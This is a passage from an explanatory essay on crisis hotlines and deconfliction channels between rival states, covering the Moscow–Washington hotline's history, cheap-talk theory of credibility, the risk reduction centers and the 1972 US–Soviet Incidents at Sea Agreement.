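# Crisis hotlines and deconfliction channels between parties that distrust each other

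## What crisis channels are and why distrust threatens them

A crisis channel is a communication link that rival governments or armed forces reserve for preventing, explaining or ending dangerous incidents between them. The best known is the hotline between Moscow and Washington, which opened in 1963. India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, and the United States and China have since set up links of their own. Only a few people use these channels, and they discuss only a few subjects. Everything else the two sides tell each other goes through speeches, diplomacy and propaganda, and each side disbelieves much of it.

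An incident over the Black Sea in 2022 illustrates the kind of message at stake. On 29 September, two armed Russian Su-27 fighters met an unarmed British surveillance aircraft, an RAF Rivet Joint, in international airspace. During the encounter, which lasted about 90 minutes, one of the fighters released a missile. Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, wrote to his Russian counterpart and suspended the patrols. On 10 October, the Russian defence ministry replied that it had investigated and that the fighter had suffered a technical malfunction. Wallace had to decide whether to believe this from a government whose invasion of Ukraine Britain was helping to resist. On 20 October, he told the House of Commons that he did not consider the release a deliberate escalation and that British analysis agreed about the malfunction (Hansard, 2022). He had also restarted the patrols with a fighter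 escort, a sensible precaution in case the explanation was wrong.

The Russian ministry's explanation was probably wrong. A year later, three senior Western defence sources gave the BBC a different account, which RNZ republished in *Russian pilot fired at British spy plane, incident covered up as 'malfunction'* (2023). They said a Russian ground controller had told the pilots something like "you have the target". One pilot took this as permission to fire, but his missile missed. The second pilot swore at him, but the first pilot released another missile, which fell from the wing. If the sources are right, the ministry gave a false cause but told the truth about the most important point, since nobody had clearly ordered an attack.

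The Rivet Joint intercepts communications, so its crew could have heard the two pilots arguing. London may therefore have known more than Moscow told it, and accepted the "malfunction" explanation without quite believing it because both governments wanted to let the matter drop. The British ministry later said it had meant to "avoid unnecessary escalation", which fits that reading.

### Who talks, about what, and how fast

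The Russian answer came eleven days after the missile. Most purpose-built channels are meant to be quicker, though they vary widely in who uses them and when.

| Type of channel | Who talks | About what | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader-to-leader hotline | Heads of state or government | Crises that could lead to war, or a war already under way | Immediately, but seldom |
| Military-to-military line | Headquarters or operations staffs | Positions, movements and mishaps of forces near each other | Minutes to hours, in some cases every day |
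| Rules of conduct with regular meetings | Crews at the scene, and officers at scheduled reviews | How ships and aircraft should behave at close quarters, and complaints about past incidents | On the spot for signals, at the next meeting for complaints |
| Advance notification | Officials at a ministry or permanent centre | Missile launches, exercises and other activity that could look like an attack | Before the event |

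Strictly speaking, a hotline is a permanent direct link between two fixed endpoints, so the word covers the leaders' line and most military lines but not the other two types. Military lines often serve for deconfliction, which means exchanging enough information about positions and plans to avoid accidental clashes, without cooperating on aims. Rules of conduct and advance notices are among what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which are agreed practices that reduce the fear of surprise without reducing either side's forces.

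In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Steven Miller (2020) of Harvard's Belfer Center distinguishes crisis management, the original purpose of the leaders' hotline, from crisis prevention, the purpose of most later channels. A direct line between two navies lets them sort out a collision before it reaches a president. The leaders' hotline bypasses the normal policy process and can temporarily leave most of a government, including its military, out of the conversation. That drawback is worth accepting in an emergency, but it makes the hotline a poor way to handle a minor collision.

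Some crisis channels are offices rather than telephone lines. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals, with staff on duty around the clock. The centers exchange the notices that arms control agreements require and allow officials below the top level to talk in a crisis.

### Escalation that neither side wants

The main danger these channels address is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through accident or misreading although neither side wanted it to. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, describes the nuclear version, where one country mistakes a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for an attack or a provocation. *Dangerous thresholds* (2008), a RAND Corporation study, distinguishes accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. The distinction between accidental and inadvertent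 escalation matters less for crisis channels, because a prompt and truthful explanation is the remedy for both accidents and misreadings.

Two governments can escalate a crisis even when neither means harm. Suppose a fighter launches a missile by mistake. The government on the receiving end cannot tell that it was a mistake, so it arms its patrols and raises its alert level. The first government, knowing that it meant no harm, can think of no innocent reason for the armed patrols and raises its own alert level. Each side acts reasonably given what it knows. In December 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the American and Soviet leaders had taken hours to arrive, American officials wrote in a working paper quoted by Miller that they feared "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response".

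An early and believable explanation stops the sequence near its start. It does not stop a government that wants a war, and such a government may well use the channel to mislead. Strategists have also wanted to use these links to limit a war once it has begun and to end it, but this too depends on both sides wanting to avoid the worst outcome.

How often wars start by accident is disputed. An article from CNAS (2024), a defence think tank in Washington, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history began without policymakers' authorisation. The Black Sea incident supports this view, since the two governments exchanged letters after a fighter fired at a crewed NATO aircraft. But the rarity of such wars is weak evidence about whether crisis channels help. Leaders may have held back because somebody explained in time, or they may have held back anyway, and there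 is no way to test what would have happened without the channels. Between nuclear powers, even a small risk of inadvertent war is a concern.

### Why the word "accident" may carry nothing

Governments have good reasons not to take each other's word. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that some bargain would nearly always leave both better off than a costly war. He found only two mechanisms that could explain war between strictly rational states. One is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A government that has sound reasons to bluff in public won't necessarily be candid on a hotline.

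Much of what passes over a crisis channel is what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be believable when a sender with something to hide would not gain by lying. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and doesn't know how able an applicant is. If she would be bored in the easy job when able and miserable in the demanding one when not, she will tell the truth about her ability, because a lie would put her in a job she dislikes. The employer can then safely believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

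The same test applies to a warship that has fired a shot across a rival's path. A navy that fired by mistake will call it an accident, but so will one that fired on purpose to see how the rival would react and now wants to escape the consequences. Since both would send the same message, the rival learns nothing from it and has reason to ignore it. This also hurts the honest navy, which can say nothing that the dishonest one wouldn't also say.

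Interests are seldom completely opposed, and a partial overlap lets messages carry some information. Farrell and Rabin discuss Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's result that a speaker with a modest reason to exaggerate can still be informative if the listener treats the statements as approximate. A job applicant who wants to seem slightly abler than she is can credibly place herself in a broad band of ability, but not at an exact point. Something similar may hold for governments after an accident. A ministry that would rather blame a machine than its own pilot may distort the cause but still tell the truth when it says it ordered no attack. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, no message can be informative, as MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* point out. Two states that would both suffer from an accidental war are not in that position, however much they dislike each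 other.

Common interest does not guarantee communication. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to choose words carefully, and the listener then has no reason to start paying attention. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, because real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" It seems less absurd between enemies. A ministry that has already decided that everything from the other government is propaganda will not bother to answer. The other government will then take less care over its messages, which will seem to the ministry to confirm its view.

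On this reasoning, a government that lies in general should be believed no more on the hotline than in public. Yet enemies do use such lines. Miller reports that North and South Korea conduct routine business over theirs every day, except when a period of tension interrupts it. The American and Russian risk reduction centres have also exchanged messages daily, and *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) recommends this practice to other rivals. Daily traffic is weak evidence of trust, because nobody gains much by lying in a test message or a routine notice, but it does show that a channel can stay open despite general distrust.

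Part of the answer may be that the two sides need only limited trust. Miller quotes an analysis by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London institute, which found that hotlines work only if each side trusts the other "to have an interest in resolving the crisis". That takes much less trust than believing the other side is honest, and each side's wish to be believed next time may strengthen it.

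### Delivery, authentication and belief

Asking whether a crisis channel works can mean asking whether messages arrive fast and intact, whether the recipient can be sure who sent them, or whether the recipient believes them. A channel can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Much of the work of delivering a message is engineering. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) lists the ways links break down, from poor maintenance and solar storms to cyberattacks and officials who decline to pick up. On 11 September 2001, Vladimir Putin, worried by the higher alert level of American nuclear forces, tried to reach George W. Bush for reassurance, but the White House could not connect them because it could not reach Bush. A dead line can itself cause alarm. In 1961, a failed link between two American commands cut the Strategic Air Command off from three missile warning systems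 and left its officers wondering whether an attack had begun.

A line that works perfectly may still carry the wrong message. Casler and Jost (2025), two political scientists, use the term "transmission noise" for the gap between what a leader means and what the message conveys once officials have drafted and sent it. They compared India's messages to China around the 1962 war with its messages to Pakistan around the 1965 war. Between the wars, India had reformed how its leaders and officials worked together. Its signals in 1962 were so muddled that Beijing misjudged its intentions, but the later ones were clear enough to help India and Pakistan reach an understanding at the Tashkent summit. A faster cable would not have made the 1962 messages any clearer. The controller's "you have the target" was an example of the same fault within a single air force.

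Authentication is a separate problem. *Playing Telephone* (Walker 2022), a study of hoax calls to leaders, opens with a call that Fidel Castro took in 2004, apparently from Hugo Chávez, the president of Venezuela. When the caller began insulting him, Castro shouted back and hung up. Russian pranksters posing as other leaders have since got through to Boris Johnson, Kamala Harris and Emmanuel Macron. Steins expects synthetic audio and video to make impersonation easier, and proposes biometric checks at each end of a crisis line, perhaps with preset codes for messages such as "No launch detected". He rates voiceprints as the check most open to misuse. A hotline with two fixed endpoints already reduces the danger, because an impostor needs access to the room or the circuit, not just a telephone number.

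None of this equipment can show whether a message is true. Even with a perfect line and perfect authentication, the recipient knows that the rival's leader said "accident" a few seconds ago but not whether it was one. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit" and notes that a government bent on deception can send lies down it as easily as reassurance. To judge a message, the recipient can compare it with its own radar tracks or intercepts, ask what the sender would gain from lying, or consult the channel record, which is the history of true and false messages sent over that line. Wallace had his own analysts and three weeks before he had to face Parliament. A commander with a few minutes and an empty radar screen has to rely on the sender's motives and the channel record.

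## The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an official message between Washington and Moscow typically took about six hours to deliver. American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first offered a settlement. Before they had drafted an answer, they received a second, harsher letter in which he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy then had two incompatible offers and could not quickly ask Khrushchev which one he meant.

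The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. Miller traces it to 1958, and in 1962 both governments included a similar link in their draft treaties on general disarmament. Soviet negotiators would not separate it from the rest of their programme, according to the preface to the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963). In December 1962 the United States proposed the link on its own. American officials wanted to reserve it for military emergencies that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy, and saw no need to list those emergencies in advance. The Soviet government accepted in April 1963, delegates signed the memorandum in Geneva on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August. It became the model for many later links, including the US–China channel for AI incidents agreed in September 2026.

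The short memorandum committed each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. It did not require either government to answer messages or to send only true ones.

### How the line worked

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, machines that send typed text over a wire and print it at the other end, not the red telephone shown in films and campaign advertisements. Under the technical annex, messages travelled by cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. Operators used a separate radio circuit through Tangier to coordinate their work, and could send messages over it if the cable failed. They needed this backup because a Danish bulldozer driver once cut the cable near Copenhagen and a Finnish farmer once ploughed it up.

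The Soviet Union sent four sets of Russian-language machines to Washington, and the United States sent four English-language sets to Moscow, so that each government could print the other's alphabet. The United States paid the rent for the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Helsinki to Moscow, and they shared the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki.

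Encryption posed an awkward problem, since each side needed to protect the messages without showing its rival how it protected its own secrets. The answer was the one-time pad, a method that cryptographers everywhere already understood. A teleprinter represents each character as a short row of ones and zeros. The encoding machine combined the message, *m*, with a tape of random characters, *k*, to produce the coded text *c*:

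*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*

The symbol ⊕ means that the machine wrote a 1 where the two digits differed and a 0 where they matched. The receiving machine applied an identical tape to the coded text and recovered the message, because *c* ⊕ *k* = *m*. If the tape is truly random and never reused, an eavesdropper learns only the message's length, since for every message of that length, some possible tape would produce it from the coded text. The United States sold the Soviet Union the machines, which a Norwegian firm had built. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages and gave copies to the other's embassy in its capital. The tapes also helped authenticate messages, since a forger needed a matching tape to produce a readable one. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, shows that the two governments trusted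 the method enough to keep it when they modernised the line.

Operators tested the circuits every hour, with the Americans sending in even hours and the Soviets in odd ones. The first American test message, in 1963, was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back", followed by the ten digits. A Soviet diplomat later asked the US secretary of state what it meant. In later tests, the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare, Mark Twain and a first-aid manual, and the Soviets sent Chekhov. The Americans avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* in case the bear offended the Soviets.

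The designers chose text because a leader speaking through an interpreter in a crisis could easily be misheard. Under the annex, each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated the message. The sender therefore controlled the exact words, and the recipient could check the original when a translation looked doubtful. Writing also let advisers read a draft before it was sent.

Later agreements mainly changed the hotline's equipment. The Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1984) records that a working group from the two delegations to the strategic arms talks negotiated the addition of satellite circuits in 1971. These came into full service in 1978. A companion agreement of 1971 named some occasions for using the line, including an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident with a nuclear weapon.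 By 1986 the line also had fax machines, which were faster than teleprinters and could carry maps and charts. State Department officials stressed this advantage in their commentary on the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* (1984). Since January 2008 the leaders' messages have gone by e-mail over a dedicated computer network, while the operators coordinate by chat.

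None of these versions was built to survive a large nuclear war. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the line could not keep Moscow and Washington connected throughout a strategic nuclear exchange. The strategists who hoped to use it to end such a war may have been relying on a line that would have failed by then.

### The Six-Day War, 1967

The line carried no substantive messages for almost four years. On the morning of 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States backed Israel, and the Soviet Union had armed Egypt and Syria. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message that morning, and by 10 June he and President Lyndon Johnson had exchanged twenty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record of American foreign policy.

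The start was clumsy. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had to have the line extended to the White House, according to *Hot Line*, a page on The Liberty Incident, a website about the attack described below. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was with Johnson that week and gave his recollections in 1968 to Nathaniel Davis of the National Security Council staff. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviets asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine before they would begin. The American operators asked Moscow how to address Kosygin, and as a result Johnson's first message went to "Comrade Kosygin". Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

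The clerks stamped the time on each message as it passed, so the records show how long each step took. The table gives the minutes elapsed since the Soviet terminal began sending. It combines the notes in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* with those on later messages in the same volume.

| Kosygin's message | Reached the US terminal | Reached Johnson | Official translation ready |
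|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June, evening | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| 7 June, morning | 5 | 16 | 62 |
| 8 June, morning | 27 | 43 | 167 |
| 8 June, midday | 3 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 June, first | 4 | 17 | No time noted |
| 10 June, second | 8 | 21 | No time noted |

Johnson usually worked from a rough translation, which was much faster than the earlier six-hour delay. People now caused more of the delay than the equipment did. On the evening of 6 June, a reply was sent 38 minutes after Johnson approved it, and the transmission took five minutes.

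A hotline can also let two leaders communicate faster than they can coordinate with their own governments. On 6 June Johnson urged Kosygin to support a United Nations resolution that combined a ceasefire with withdrawal. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. The hotline was working well, but the Soviet government's link to its representative in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, was not, and in the meantime he agreed to a simple ceasefire with no withdrawal. Thompson thought Washington would probably have accepted the resolution with withdrawal, which suited Moscow better.

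Some of what the two leaders told each other was easy to check. Egypt had accused American carrier aircraft of joining the Israeli attacks. On 6 June, Johnson denied this in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* and asked Kosygin to correct Cairo, "since you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Kosygin had little need to rely on Johnson's word.

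### The notice about the USS Liberty

The message that people usually cite as the hotline's success came two days later. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. An American carrier launched warplanes towards the scene, and Soviet observers could see them heading for Egypt, days after Cairo had accused the Americans of bombing Egypt. At 11:17 a.m. Washington time, Johnson told Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error, that American aircraft were on their way, and that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight". The message reached Moscow in seven minutes. About an hour later Kosygin replied that he had passed it to Gamal Abdel Nasser, the Egyptian president.

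Johnson's account was not quite true. Admiral William Martin, who commanded the fleet, had ordered eight armed attack aircraft to defend the ship, with fighters to protect them. In *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* (1967), he authorised the pilots to use force "including destruction as necessary". The Pentagon had his report on the armed aircraft by 10:13. Johnson's description was also out of date, since at 10:40 Martin had ordered the carriers to recall the aircraft, apparently without the White House knowing. Johnson also called the *Liberty* an "auxiliary ship", which left out that she was there to intercept communications.

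Yet Johnson told the truth about what mattered to Moscow, which was that the aircraft would not join the war against Egypt. Soviet observers would have discovered a lie within the hour, and nothing Johnson could have gained from a fight with the Soviet Union would have outweighed the harm of being caught. Thompson called it "a very successful use of the hot line" and said that it had made a big impression on the Russians, but he was an American diplomat recalling the Soviet reaction seventeen months later. Kosygin's decision to forward the message to Nasser is better evidence that the Soviets believed it, because he would hardly have forwarded a message he thought was a trick.

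How much the hotline added is less clear. A State Department official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with the same explanation at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message was sent, and called again at 11:00 to say that the attackers were Israeli. The hotline message carried the president's authority and may have reached Kosygin sooner than the embassy's report did, but the published exchange does not show that he would have misread the flight without the message.

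### Threats on the same line

On 10 June, as the Israeli army advanced in Syria, Kosygin threatened over the hotline that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, if the fighting did not stop within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, recalled that people in the White House Situation Room spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting.

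Johnson replied calmly on the hotline that, according to the Israelis, the firing was believed to have stopped. He also turned the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean to show resolve. He didn't announce the move to Kosygin and didn't need to, because Soviet submarines were shadowing the fleet and, as Helms had pointed out, would report it at once.

Kosygin's next message left Moscow five minutes after Johnson's left Washington. He wrote that he was in constant touch with Damascus and that the information about the ceasefire was wrong. Johnson had been careful to attribute the claim to Israel, but he had still passed it on, and according to Thompson the president's advisers thought the Israelis were probably still advancing. During the exchange, Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, called in the Israeli ambassador, told him that the assurance had gone to the Russians,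 and asked whether it was correct. The note of the meeting, which the State Department printed in the same volume as Martin's telegram, reads: "It had better be or our credibility with the Russians would suffer."

Katzenbach worried about protecting Washington's reputation on the hotline, because the United States had just risked some of it by relying on the word of a third government. The secret messages had not settled the matter, but the danger passed within hours. Televised proceedings at the United Nations showed that Israel had accepted ceasefire arrangements, and the fighting died down.

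During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, drafted a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure", as Kissinger put it in a memoir that Miller quotes. The officials who proposed the line in 1962 had wanted it for emergencies, but their successors found that sending a message on it was a useful way to show they were serious.

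### The 1973 war

The key messages on the most dangerous night of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war went through the Soviet embassy, although people often link that night to the hotline. On 23 October, with a new ceasefire failing, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain to President Nixon about Israeli violations, and Nixon replied on the same line. Late on 24 October, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, telephoned Kissinger, by now secretary of state, and read him a much graver message from Brezhnev. It proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together, and warned that if Nixon refused, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

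American officials answered by raising the alert level of their forces around the world. They sent the written reply, in Nixon's name, to Dobrynin's embassy before dawn. Brezhnev did not send the troops, and the confrontation eased.

The embassy route had advantages over the hotline. Kissinger and Ambassador Dobrynin had dealt with each other privately for years, and Kissinger could question Dobrynin by telephone about what a message meant, whereas the hotline was a teleprinter link. Having a hotline therefore did not guarantee that the gravest warning would be sent over it, and the 1973 crisis is poor evidence for or against the hotline.

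### Afghanistan, 1979

Before December 1979, the two sides had used the hotline for partial truths, second-hand assurances and threats. That month, Brezhnev used it to defend a false account of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Soviet troops had begun entering Afghanistan in large numbers around Christmas. On 27 December they overthrew its government and killed the president, Hafizullah Amin. That day Soviet officials told the American ambassador in Moscow that the troops had come at the request of the Afghan leadership. The next day President Jimmy Carter used the teletype line to demand that they withdraw, as UPI (1979) reported. In his message, which the teaching site Alpha History reproduces in *Carter protests Soviet invasion of Afghanistan*, Carter (1979) rejected the Soviet explanation and pointed out that the troops had overthrown the government that had supposedly invited them.

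Brezhnev's reply reached the White House early on 29 December. The Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979) records that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had approved the text and ordered it sent by the direct line. Brezhnev wrote that the Afghan government had been asking for troops for almost two years, most recently on 26 December. He invoked the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and promised to withdraw completely once the reasons for the request had gone. He added that it seemed "strange" for Carter to doubt that there had been a request.

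Brezhnev's reply was misleading partly because some of it was true. Afghan leaders had asked for Soviet troops several times, but Brezhnev left out that the troops had then killed the president whose government had asked for them and installed a rival in his place.

Years later, Carter said of Brezhnev's reply, "I knew that his response was not honest", in an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University. In the same interview he misremembered his own message as a mild inquiry about Soviet intentions, but its text shows that he had rejected the Soviet story before Brezhnev repeated it.

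Carter also had reasons for doubt unrelated to the hotline. American intelligence was watching the airlift. He told the same interviewer that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had once looked him in the eye and denied that any Soviets were in Ethiopia, although American intercepts had supplied the names of Soviet generals there. *Jimmy's Tale of Russian Deceit* (1980), a press cutting kept in the CIA's files, linked the hotline exchange to an earlier encounter between Carter and Gromyko.

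The hotline worked perfectly that weekend in technical terms. The reply was fast, private and certainly authentic, and the whole Soviet leadership stood behind it. But Brezhnev's story was no more credible over the hotline than when Soviet officials told it to an ambassador. He had every reason to maintain it whether or not Carter believed it, because an admission would have undercut what his government was telling everyone else, and a government in that position will say the same thing on every channel.

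The two governments kept the hotline running despite a lie at this level, and less than five years later, in one of the worst periods of the Cold War, they agreed to add fax machines. They may have distinguished between Brezhnev's defence of a policy, which nobody expected to be candid, and a warning about an accident, though no accident with a nuclear weapon ever tested that distinction. Or they may have thought a line they couldn't fully trust was better than none.

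### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The centers that the two governments created in 1987 handle routine notices, while the hotline is kept for crises. Duty officers exchange the notices between the State Department on the American side and the defence ministry on the Russian. A typical notice gives the kind of missile, the launch area and the expected time of a test. The officers fill in agreed formats, which leave little to translate or argue about. Over the years, the two governments expanded the centers' work to cover notices under more than sixteen treaties and agreements.

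A launch notice is also easy to check. If Russia announces a launch, American satellites with infrared sensors can detect whether it happens, so the United States doesn't have to trust the Russian government in general. A false notice would also undermine a system that protects both countries from false alarms.

The centers have occasionally carried warnings as well as notices. On 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the vote. The message went over a link that the two governments had set up in 2013 for dangerous incidents in computer networks, although some reports said that it went by the hotline or the "red phone". Obama had already given the same warning in September, so the choice of channel mainly added emphasis, much as Kissinger's message had in 1971. It was an odd use of a system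 designed for notices that the other side can verify, since the two governments did not agree that there had been any interference.

The notice of 21 November 2024 was much closer to the centers' original purpose. That day Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and outside observers could not tell in the first minutes of flight whether it was carrying any. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had warned the United States shortly before the launch through the risk reduction channel. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said the notice had gone out half an hour beforehand, although Russia had no duty to send one for a missile of that range.

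On the same day, President Putin said on television that Russia considered itself entitled to strike the military facilities of countries that let Ukraine use their weapons against Russian territory. Russia thus threatened the West in public and sent Washington an accurate warning in private within hours. These actions were compatible because Putin wanted Western governments to fear the missile but had no reason to want American officers to mistake it for the start of a nuclear attack. This case is better evidence for narrow channels than years of routine traffic because the notice was true, the moment was dangerous, and relations were about as bad as they had been since the Cold War.

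### What remains in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The treaty had required both countries to send regular notices about missiles and bombers through the risk reduction centers. Many of these notices stopped in 2023, after Russia suspended its participation in February and the United States began withholding most of its own notices in June.

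The centers rest on the 1987 agreement rather than on New START, and a separate 1988 agreement covers advance notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending those launch notices. The treaty's expiry therefore removed most of the detailed information about each side's forces but left the legal basis for the messages that matter most in a false alarm. An American officer in 2026 has less information for judging an unexpected launch, which makes a truthful notice more valuable.

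The leaders' line is harder to assess because neither government publishes its traffic. Outsiders cannot tell whether it carried a substantive message in 2026. On 20 November 2024, the day before the strike on Dnipro, Peskov said that a secure line between the two presidents existed and could carry video, but was not in use. Presidents Trump and Putin have since spoken by telephone several times, in calls that both governments announced.

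## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

The leaders' hotline could do little for two captains about to collide, and in the 1960s American and Soviet warships often came that close, sometimes on purpose. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who headed the US Navy in the early 1970s, had commanded a ship in the Baltic in 1962 and called such encounters "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". David Winkler, who wrote the main history of the agreement that set rules for these encounters, quotes him in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

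Most of the early incidents happened near Soviet coasts. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began sailing much further from home, and its ships harassed American carrier groups. They aimed weapons, fired flares, shone searchlights at crews and manoeuvred dangerously while the Americans were refuelling or flying aircraft. A carrier launching aircraft has to hold a steady course into the wind, so a ship that cuts across its path forces the captain to stop the launch or risk a collision. American jets also flew low over Soviet ships, and Zumwalt conceded that "it took two to play the game". Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet Navy's commander, wrote that the jets shadowed cargo ships with "intent to intimidate".

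On 10 May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day she collided with another. Gerald Ford, the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire when Soviet ships challenged it in this way. In April 1968 President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on safety at sea. A month later a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing everyone aboard the bomber (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*).

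The Soviet government took two and a half years to accept the offer. In October 1971, at a reception in Leningrad during the first round of talks, a Soviet captain gave an American delegate one reason for accepting it. The Soviet Navy had grown so fast that it had put officers in their early thirties in command of its new missile ships, and it worried that some of them lacked the maturity and skill for the job. The American recalled this two decades later, but it would be an unusual thing to invent. Winkler suspects that prestige mattered too, because the navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services and an agreement would make it the only one with a direct relationship with its American counterpart.

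### The rules

John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit with Brezhnev. Most of it covered how crews should behave when they met. The table lists the main rules, as Pedrozo and the Federation of American Scientists summarise them, and the conduct they were meant to stop.

| Conduct in the 1960s | Rule of 1972 |
|---|---|
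| Cutting through a rival's formation | Ships near a formation must not hinder its manoeuvres |
| Crowding a ship that is refuelling or handling aircraft | Other ships must stay well clear |
| Shadowing at very close range | Surveillance ships must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision |
| Aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes | No simulated attacks on ships or aircraft |
| Blinding a crew with searchlights, or firing flares at a ship | No lighting up another ship's bridge or launching objects towards it |
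| Low passes by aircraft | Pilots must approach with caution and perform no aerobatics over ships |

The agreement let each navy keep spying on the other. *Main elements of the relevant agreements* (Raynova, 2016), an annex compiled for a study of military incidents, quotes the rule that a surveillance ship must avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it watches. In seamen's language, embarrassing a ship means getting in its way. The rule is a nearly pure form of deconfliction, because it presupposed that Soviet trawlers full of antennas would keep following American carriers and required only that they do so safely.

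Each side also promised notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any action at sea that could endanger ships or aircraft. When ships came within sight of each other without warning, they were to use standard international signals to show what they were about to do. In 1974 the navies added their own table of signals. A ship sends "Yankee Victor One" to show that the next signals come from this table, according to the U.S. Navy's instructions to commanders, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008). Crews can send the signals by flag, flashing light or radio. Like a missile launch notice, such a signal is easy to check, because the other captain can watch what the ship does next.

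The agreement at first protected only military ships and aircraft. A May 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships and other non-military vessels, which partly addressed Gorshkov's complaint about the jets.

### What the negotiators left out

Soviet delegates wanted fixed minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused, partly to protect their spying. Soviet intelligence could learn a good deal about American warships during open days in foreign ports, but Soviet ships were much less accessible, so American crews had to get close to them at sea. The Americans also feared setting a precedent for the wider law of the sea negotiations then under way. Some American participants later told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been a sincere attempt to deal with a real danger.

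The Soviet side gave way, as it had on other points. After the first round, Henry Kissinger told Nixon in a memorandum that the provisional understanding met all the major American objectives (filed with Sonnenfeldt, 1971, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*). The Soviets had agreed to put off discussing the encounters between aircraft that worried them, though they expected some progress in the second round. Under the final text, pilots are to be careful near the other side's aircraft and may not make mock attacks on them, but the text again specifies no distance.

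Submerged submarines are the other large gap. The agreement covers submarines only on the surface, and the United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The likely reason is that submarines survive by hiding. A captain trailing a Soviet missile submarine could not signal his intentions without giving himself away, and a navy that complained about an underwater encounter would reveal what it could hear.

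### Complaints, film and a yearly meeting

The agreement sent complaints through naval attachés, who represent their navies at embassies. Under the US Navy's 2008 instructions, a commander who believes a Russian crew has broken the rules reports it promptly by message, and headquarters can raise it with the Russian attaché soon afterwards. According to the instructions, these exchanges "are not diplomatic protests", so the accused navy has a chance to find out what its ship did before anyone has to defend it in public.

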